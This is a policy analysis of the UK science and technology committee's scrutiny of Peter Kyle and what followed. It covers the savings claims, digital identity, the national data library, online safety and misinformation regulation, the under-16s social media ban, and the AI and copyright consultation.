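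The committee asked DSIT about the £45 billion of savings in March 2025, and a junior minister replied on 10 April. An MP later used that letter to ask the Treasury why the savings were missing from the June spending review. Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, answered that the figure was a long-term estimate of potential benefits. The Treasury was therefore not counting on the money. The figure is more than 1.7 times the whole digital budget, so most of the gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as saving public sector staff time. A doctor who saves an hour can see more patients, but the Treasury saves no money unless the health service employs fewer people or buys less.

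DSIT's own planned savings were much smaller. Onwurah told Kendall that the department had committed to saving £32 million a year by 2028–29, which she calculated as less than 0.5% of its budget. Mian said much of this would come from merging human resources, finance and communications teams. He added that Microsoft's AI assistant was saving the average DSIT employee about half an hour a day, but he did not put a cash value on it.

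Onwurah thought the blueprint lacked detail. DSIT had promised a more detailed roadmap for summer 2025 but missed that date. Onwurah said this was partly to align the roadmap with Kendall's priorities, though Kendall had just told her that they were the same as Kyle's. Kendall now said she wanted "a good slot" for the publicity and agreed to January.

The roadmap came out in January 2026, as Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026) confirms. In June the committee reported that the government had a vision but no clear plan for delivering it, and that the roadmap should have included overall measures of progress. Kyle had asked members to judge him on digital transformation, but eighteen months later they still had no agreed way to measure it. The committee also treated the £45 billion figure as an example of hype, which it said confused and demoralised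 civil servants.

### One Login and digital identity

GOV.UK One Login gives people a single account for government services. Correction 3 raised the download figure for its identity-checking app from 7 million to 8.8 million. It is the only one of the seven corrections that improves on Kyle's original claim. By December 2025 people had set up about 13 million One Login accounts. Accounts and downloads are different measures, so the two figures do not give a growth rate, but both show wide use. Newer products had much lower uptake. The GOV.UK app, still being tested, had 250,000 downloads, and DSIT had issued 11,000 digital veterans' cards.

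Kyle's plan for digital identity was separate from this. Private companies, not the government, would issue digital IDs that people could use to rent a flat or get into a bar, and the government would give a quality mark to those that met its standards. Gardner asked whether the companies could check people against official records such as driving licences, as One Login could. Kyle said the government could confirm that people were who they claimed to be, but did not explain how.

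Kyle had cited the £800 million market as evidence that people wanted private IDs. Correction 4 replaced that figure with the £700 million a year that the Data (Use and Access) Bill's identity measures would bring to the economy, so the corrected answer no longer includes a figure for demand.

Onwurah asked if every British citizen who wanted a digital ID could have one as soon as the bill passed. Kyle replied, "Via the private sector, yes." The bill became law in June 2025. That September, weeks after Kyle left DSIT, Keir Starmer announced a state-issued digital ID, which people would need in order to prove their right to work. Jones, by then at the Cabinet Office, took charge of the policy, and DSIT was to build the system. In December Mian could not tell the committee what it would cost. He did not recognise the £1.8 billion figure used by the Office for Budget Responsibility, and said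 that DSIT would have a good estimate only after consulting on the design.

Starmer later dropped the compulsory element, which the committee supported. In July 2026 Andy Burnham scrapped the scheme. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that Burnham planned to spend the money on a tax cut on electricity bills, and that Jones then revealed nobody had costed the scheme. Mian had said that departments would pay for it from their existing budgets, so it is unclear how much money there was to redirect.

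### The national data library

A pregnant member of Kyle's private office had to carry a yellow card on which maternity staff wrote her notes by hand. If she went into early labour without it, other staff could not see them. The data bill would make NHS bodies use common standards. The national data library was Kyle's most ambitious idea for public data. Over time, it would make data from the whole public sector compatible, so that public bodies could share it where necessary and researchers could study it in anonymous form.

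Josh Simons asked whether the government might also use the library to deliver services. Kyle said its main purpose for now was science, and that he would consult at every step. He recalled that earlier governments had lost the public argument over genetically modified crops despite solid evidence. In December 2024 the library was still in its "scoping phase", and he warned that it would take a long time.

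The government has since launched a library. Its page on the *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) gives the launch date as June 2025, but June 2026 is more likely because DSIT set up that group to advise on the library's design only in September 2025. Wray's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* describes how the government turned its existing open data site, data.gov.uk, into a single gateway to selected public data. The site, now called the *National Data Library*, has collections on subjects such as company information, flooding, house ownership and public transport, and a manual on sharing data safely. This catalogue is useful, but it does not give a hospital and a council's social care team a way to share information about the same person, which Darlington had asked Kyle about.

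### Where the work went in July 2026

When Burnham closed DSIT, digital identity policy and the national data library joined GDS in the culture department, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office took on AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund moved with science policy to the business department, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

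There is a case for putting research money next to industrial policy, since Onwurah herself had told Kyle that Britain was good at ideas and bad at turning them into jobs. Moving GDS is harder to defend. Ball argues that its early successes depended on the Cabinet Office's power to make reluctant departments co-operate, and the culture department has little power to do that. GDS had also moved only two years earlier, in 2024, and Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* quotes Onwurah citing her committee's finding that this move had caused delays.

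The new arrangement also separates work that Kyle had brought together. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of GDS, noted that the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence would report to the culture department. The civil servants who build AI tools for government therefore work for a different department from the one responsible for getting the civil service to use them.

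## Online safety, and the dispute over AI and copyright

In the last question of the hearing (Q47), Josh Simons asked whether existing laws and public bodies could act fast enough against social media algorithms that promote disinformation, "as we saw in the riots". The riots had followed the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, when false claims about the killer spread online. Simons acknowledged that Kyle had only 30 seconds to answer, and Onwurah said the committee already had an inquiry on the subject.

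### Kyle's answer at Q47

Kyle began with the algorithms that public bodies use, which Simons had not asked about. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, he wanted every department to publish regular reports on them. The reports follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for explaining what an algorithm does and why a public body uses it. Correction 7 softens his criticism of how few reports his predecessors had published but does not change his own promise. He set no date for meeting it, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

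Kyle complained that social media companies can release a product without first proving that it is safe, while the makers of everything on the table in front of him, down to the bottles and pens, had to prove it. He gave intimate image abuse as an example of the approach he wanted. Some weeks earlier he had used a power that would soon make companies prove that their algorithms kept such images off their services, and remove within a reasonable time any that got through. He added that he could not achieve online safety just by legislating, and that Britain would need "statecraft" with other governments, particularly the United States, and with the companies.

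The example does not help much with disinformation. Sharing an intimate image without consent is a crime, so a company knows what it has to remove. A false rumour about a murder suspect is often legal, and it may be hours before anyone can show that it is false. Testing a social network before release is also of limited help, because the danger depends partly on what people later post there.

Kyle did not say whether the law was adequate, and the closest he came was "We are not there yet." He said the next step was a set of rules, including age verification, due from Ofcom, the online safety regulator, in summer 2025. Those rules were mainly for children and would do little about what adults read during a riot.

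### The committee's report on misinformation

The committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, published in July 2025, concluded that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the unrest even if it had been fully in force. The Act requires services to tackle illegal content and protect children from harmful content. It has few measures against content that is legal but harmful to adults, which includes most misinformation.

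Within hours of the Southport attack, people were sharing claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called Ali Al-Shakati. The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could release. The committee received what it called overwhelming evidence that online activity, including recommendation algorithms, played a key part in the violence. These algorithms choose what each user sees, usually to keep people on a site longer so they see more adverts. They do not reliably separate harmless popular posts from harmful ones.

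At the end of Kyle's hearing, Onwurah had asked him to encourage Elon Musk to give evidence if the two men had any contact. Musk's company X sent a government affairs director, and Google, Meta and TikTok also sent witnesses. The major platforms did not give the committee the detailed, current account of their algorithms that it asked for.

The committee wanted the government to make platforms rank misleading posts lower in users' feeds once fact-checkers had identified them, if the posts could cause significant harm. Platforms can do this. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State* (2026) records Onwurah telling ministers in April 2026 that Meta had described cutting engagement with content by up to 80–90% by ranking it lower. Acting quickly is harder, because fact-checkers need reliable information to check a claim against, and there was little of it on the first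 day after Southport. An emergency protocol, on which Ofcom was already consulting, might help more in those hours. The committee supported the protocol and wanted it to cover small but risky sites and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

The committee also asked for:

- independent research with full access to the platforms' recommendation systems, and fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was higher, for companies that failed to act on significant harm
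- a right for users to delete the data that a recommendation algorithm holds about them
- an annual government report to Parliament on misinformation
- a new regulator for digital advertising, or wider powers for Ofcom, because adverts can earn money for people who publish harmful content
- a law on generative AI platforms, with risk assessments for Ofcom and permanent labels on AI-generated media

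Members wrote that neither government nor companies should be arbiters of truth. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to demote misleading posts, because someone has to choose the fact-checkers and decide how much harm is significant. The demand for research access poses less risk to free speech, because access would show what the algorithms do without changing what anyone sees.

### What the government accepted and refused

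Kyle had left DSIT by the time the government replied. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the reply, together with Ofcom's, on 17 October 2025. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) that the government and Ofcom agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but rejected several recommendations. MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025) reports that they opposed wider legal duties on misinformation, algorithms and online adverts, arguing that existing powers were enough.

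The government acknowledged the problem with advertising and kept it "under review". According to *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, it did not want new measures to undermine the value of advertising to other businesses, and it pointed to the work of the Advertising Standards Authority and industry groups. This did not answer the committee's objection that the industry seemed unable or unwilling to regulate itself.

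The government also refused to legislate for generative AI, saying that the Online Safety Act already covered AI-generated content and services. Ofcom had told the committee that the legal position was "not entirely clear".

### AI chatbots

The uncertainty comes from how the Act defines services. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* lists three kinds of service that the Act covers: those that let users share content with one another, those that search more than one website or database, and those that publish pornography. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore fall under the Act, while one that only answers a single user from its training may not.

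Onwurah raised this in the Commons in November 2025, asking when the Act would cover a chatbot's advice. The minister had just told MPs that the Act covered some chatbots and that Liz Kendall had commissioned work on possible gaps, according to Westminster Brief's *Online safety*. Four months after the government told the committee that no new law was necessary, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced on 16 February 2026 that every chatbot provider would have duties on illegal content. SWGfL, an online safety charity, describes this as closing a loophole.

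Starmer's announcement met only some of the committee's requests. Members had also asked for risk assessments of misleading output and an explanation of how each model handles sensitive topics. At the end of April 2026, Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the two Acts to mean tougher safeguarding for chatbot providers, especially for children. In July, replying to a consultation on children's lives online, the UK Government was still promising further action on chatbots.

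### Children's safety and the under-16s ban

The rules that Kyle had promised for summer 2025 took effect on 25 July. From then on, services that children are likely to use had to protect them from harmful material, and pornography sites had to check ages effectively. Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that every provider covered by the Act must find out whether children are likely to use its service. If so, it must assess the risks and act on them.

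Ofcom has enforced the rules. In September 2026 it fined the pornography provider Xgroovy £700,000 for inadequate age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a legal request for information, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026). The wider effect on children is less clear. At a Lords hearing on 3 November 2026, Baroness Keeley cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026, a transcript that witnesses and members had not yet had a chance to correct). Nine months is a short period, and age checks on pornography sites do not change what teenagers see in their social media feeds. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, Woodhouse (2026) expects the whole Act to be in operation by mid-2027, more than three and a half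 years after Parliament passed it.

Without waiting for that, DSIT announced on 15 June 2026 that it would ban under-16s from social media, as Australia had done. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) cites a consultation in which nine in ten parents supported a ban and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not use at least some platforms. After DSIT closed, the culture department took over the policy.

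From 26 May 2027, platforms will have to use age checks to keep out under-16s, under regulations that the government announced on 7 December 2026 and planned to lay before Parliament the next day. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport expects the ban to cover services including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, X, Reddit and Discord (*Childhood first*, 2026). The ban will apply where people can see other users' posts and the platform either has an endless feed or combines features such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms with prominent ways to interact. Messaging apps, learning apps and music services will stay open to children.

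*UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many adults will also have to prove their age. The government says many others will not need to, for example because they have had an account for more than 16 years or have linked it to a credit card. In October, Ofcom supported four methods of checking age.

Another set of regulations, due by May 2027, would come closer to Kyle's principle of proving safety first. The government intends to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on all services, unless a company can persuade it that the risks are manageable. The algorithms that recommend posts to adults face no such test. The ban is meant to protect under-16s from such algorithms, but it would not have changed what most people saw after Southport.

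The committee was still pressing for its own recommendations in spring 2026, when it asked for legislation in the new parliamentary session. Onwurah also wrote in her letter that the shortage of data on how algorithms work should not delay action on known problems.

### The plan for an opt-out from AI training

Nobody had raised copyright at Kyle's hearing, but two weeks later, on 17 December 2024, the government opened a consultation on it. In Britain, a company generally needs the owner's permission to copy protected work to train a commercial AI model. The government preferred an exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. This would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to, unless the owner had opted out. The plan depended on workable technology for opting out and on developers disclosing more about what they used.

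The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and the Culture, Media and Sport Committee took evidence jointly on 4 February 2025. Google and OpenAI declined to appear because the consultation was still open. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition argued for easier access to data (*Oral evidence*, 2025). She said bigger and more varied collections produced better models, and that start-ups could move to the United States, Japan, Singapore or Israel, which had more permissive rules. She compared a model to a student who learns from books without copying them out.

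Ali wanted a broader exception with no opt-out. If owners could change their minds, she said, small firms would have to keep checking millions of items, while the largest companies could afford the expense. Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the culture committee, questioned the comparison with America. Developers there rely on "fair use", a defence that allows some copying without permission, and she pointed out that courts were still hearing cases on whether it covered AI training.

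The main objection to an opt-out is that it shifts work from AI developers to copyright owners. A photographer would have to know about the system, register a refusal and hope that every developer found it. James Smith, whose company Human Native AI ran a marketplace for training data, told MPs that AI companies had already consumed most of the internet. He wanted the government to support licensing, under which developers pay for material. Licensing also takes work, because to license one television programme, a producer may have to clear the rights of writers, actors and musicians, whose contracts did not mention AI until recently.

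Sebastian Posth, who helped develop an international standard for identifying digital content, explained that an opt-out needs a way to recognise a work, a way to attach the owner's wishes to it and an agreed vocabulary for those wishes. Labels inside a file are unreliable because they often disappear when people share it. Posth's standard instead uses a code calculated from the content, so anyone with a similar copy can generate a similar code and look up the owner's wishes in a public record. Owners can update the record later, but this does not remove their work from models that companies have already trained. Posth said creators would prefer licensing or an opt-in system.

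### The letters of February and March 2025

Onwurah and Dinenage sent a joint response to Kyle and Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, on 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation. *MPs respond to AI, copyright consultation* (Mann, 2025) reports that they wanted fair payment for creative work to be the guiding principle, and that they wanted practical steps to show what data developers had used.

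Kyle and Nandy (2025) replied on 21 March that they had received more than 11,500 responses, had made no decision and could not give a timetable. Officials were planning technical working groups. The ministers wanted British rules that developers would respect "wherever training occurs", but the letter did not explain how to enforce them abroad.

They made one firm commitment, that the government would not legislate for the exception "unless and until" there were workable ways for owners to reserve their rights. This addressed the worry that the technology was not ready, but not the objection that developers should have to ask first, because even a perfect opt-out would leave owners responsible for reserving their rights.

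### The Lords amendment

By then the dispute had spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, led a campaign in the Lords to add a transparency duty. Her amendment would have made ministers write regulations requiring AI companies to disclose which copyright works they had used. Copyright owners could then have sought payment or gone to court.

Kyle argued against the amendment in the Commons on 22 May 2025. He accepted the need for transparency but did not want to legislate for it alone. He preferred to settle it together with licensing, technical standards and enforcement once the government had studied the consultation responses.

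There was a good case for starting with disclosure, because a copyright owner who does not know that a company has used a work cannot license it or sue. The government had also made greater transparency a condition of its own plan, which made it harder to argue that a disclosure duty was premature. Disclosure alone would not get anyone paid, however. In June 2025, for instance, Getty Images dropped its High Court claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

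The Commons rejected the amendment, and the Lords sent versions of it back several times before giving way in June. In return, the Act required an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. Kyle set out the final concessions in a letter of 6 June, which Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) summarises. The government would publish both documents within nine months instead of twelve, with a progress statement after six. The report would also cover enforcement and models trained overseas, but none of these measures required AI companies to disclose anything.

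### The parliamentary working group

In the same letter Kyle announced a cross-party working group of MPs and peers on AI and copyright and invited committee chairs to nominate members. Chris Bryant, a minister in both DSIT and the culture department, told the Commons on 10 June that the working group would be separate from two technical groups for the creative and AI industries, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

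Onwurah and Dinenage objected, as did Meg Hillier, chair of the Liaison Committee. Beyond The Vote's *Joint letter from the Chairs* (2025) quotes their complaint that the plan was unclear about objectives and results. They also wanted to avoid "even the appearance of confusion" between helping ministers develop a policy and holding them to account for it. An MP who had helped DSIT shape its copyright policy in private would have found it awkward to criticise that policy later on a select committee.

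Kyle apologised on 19 June, the day the bill became law. Beyond The Vote quotes his explanation that "in our haste to reassure MPs and peers" the government had failed to discuss the plan with the Chairs first. He said DSIT would run the group to keep interested members in touch with ministers, and that it should not duplicate the committees' work. A written answer from Patrick Vallance on 25 July shows the government had still not settled the group's plans or membership.

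### The 2026 reports and the present position

The progress statement published in December 2025 gave the government little reason to keep its original plan. Only 3% of respondents to the consultation's online survey supported the opt-out, while 88% wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case. Creators and their supporters were far more likely than others to respond, so these figures don't measure public opinion, though they do show that the plan had little support among the people it was supposed to reassure.

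The government published the full report and the economic assessment on 18 March 2026, just inside the nine-month limit. It no longer preferred an opt-out. According to Beyond The Vote (2026), Nandy and Kendall told the culture committee that they had listened and would not decide on legislation until they had more evidence about licensing, court cases and developments abroad.

According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, the government planned instead to consult on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance, and to set up a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. It would also review the tools creators can use to control their work online, and form a group to look at the needs of smaller creative organisations. A new marketplace, the Creative Content Exchange, would license digitised cultural material to developers. Wiggin's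 *AI, copyright and the creative industries* adds that the review would cover good practice on disclosing training data, and that the taskforce was due to make interim proposals in autumn 2026.

Existing copyright law therefore still applies, with neither the exception that AI developers wanted nor the disclosure duty that the Lords voted for. Creators have kept their legal right to refuse permission, and the government has dropped the proposal they most disliked. But creators have no general right to find out whether a company has trained on their work, and much of that training takes place in countries where British copyright law does not apply.
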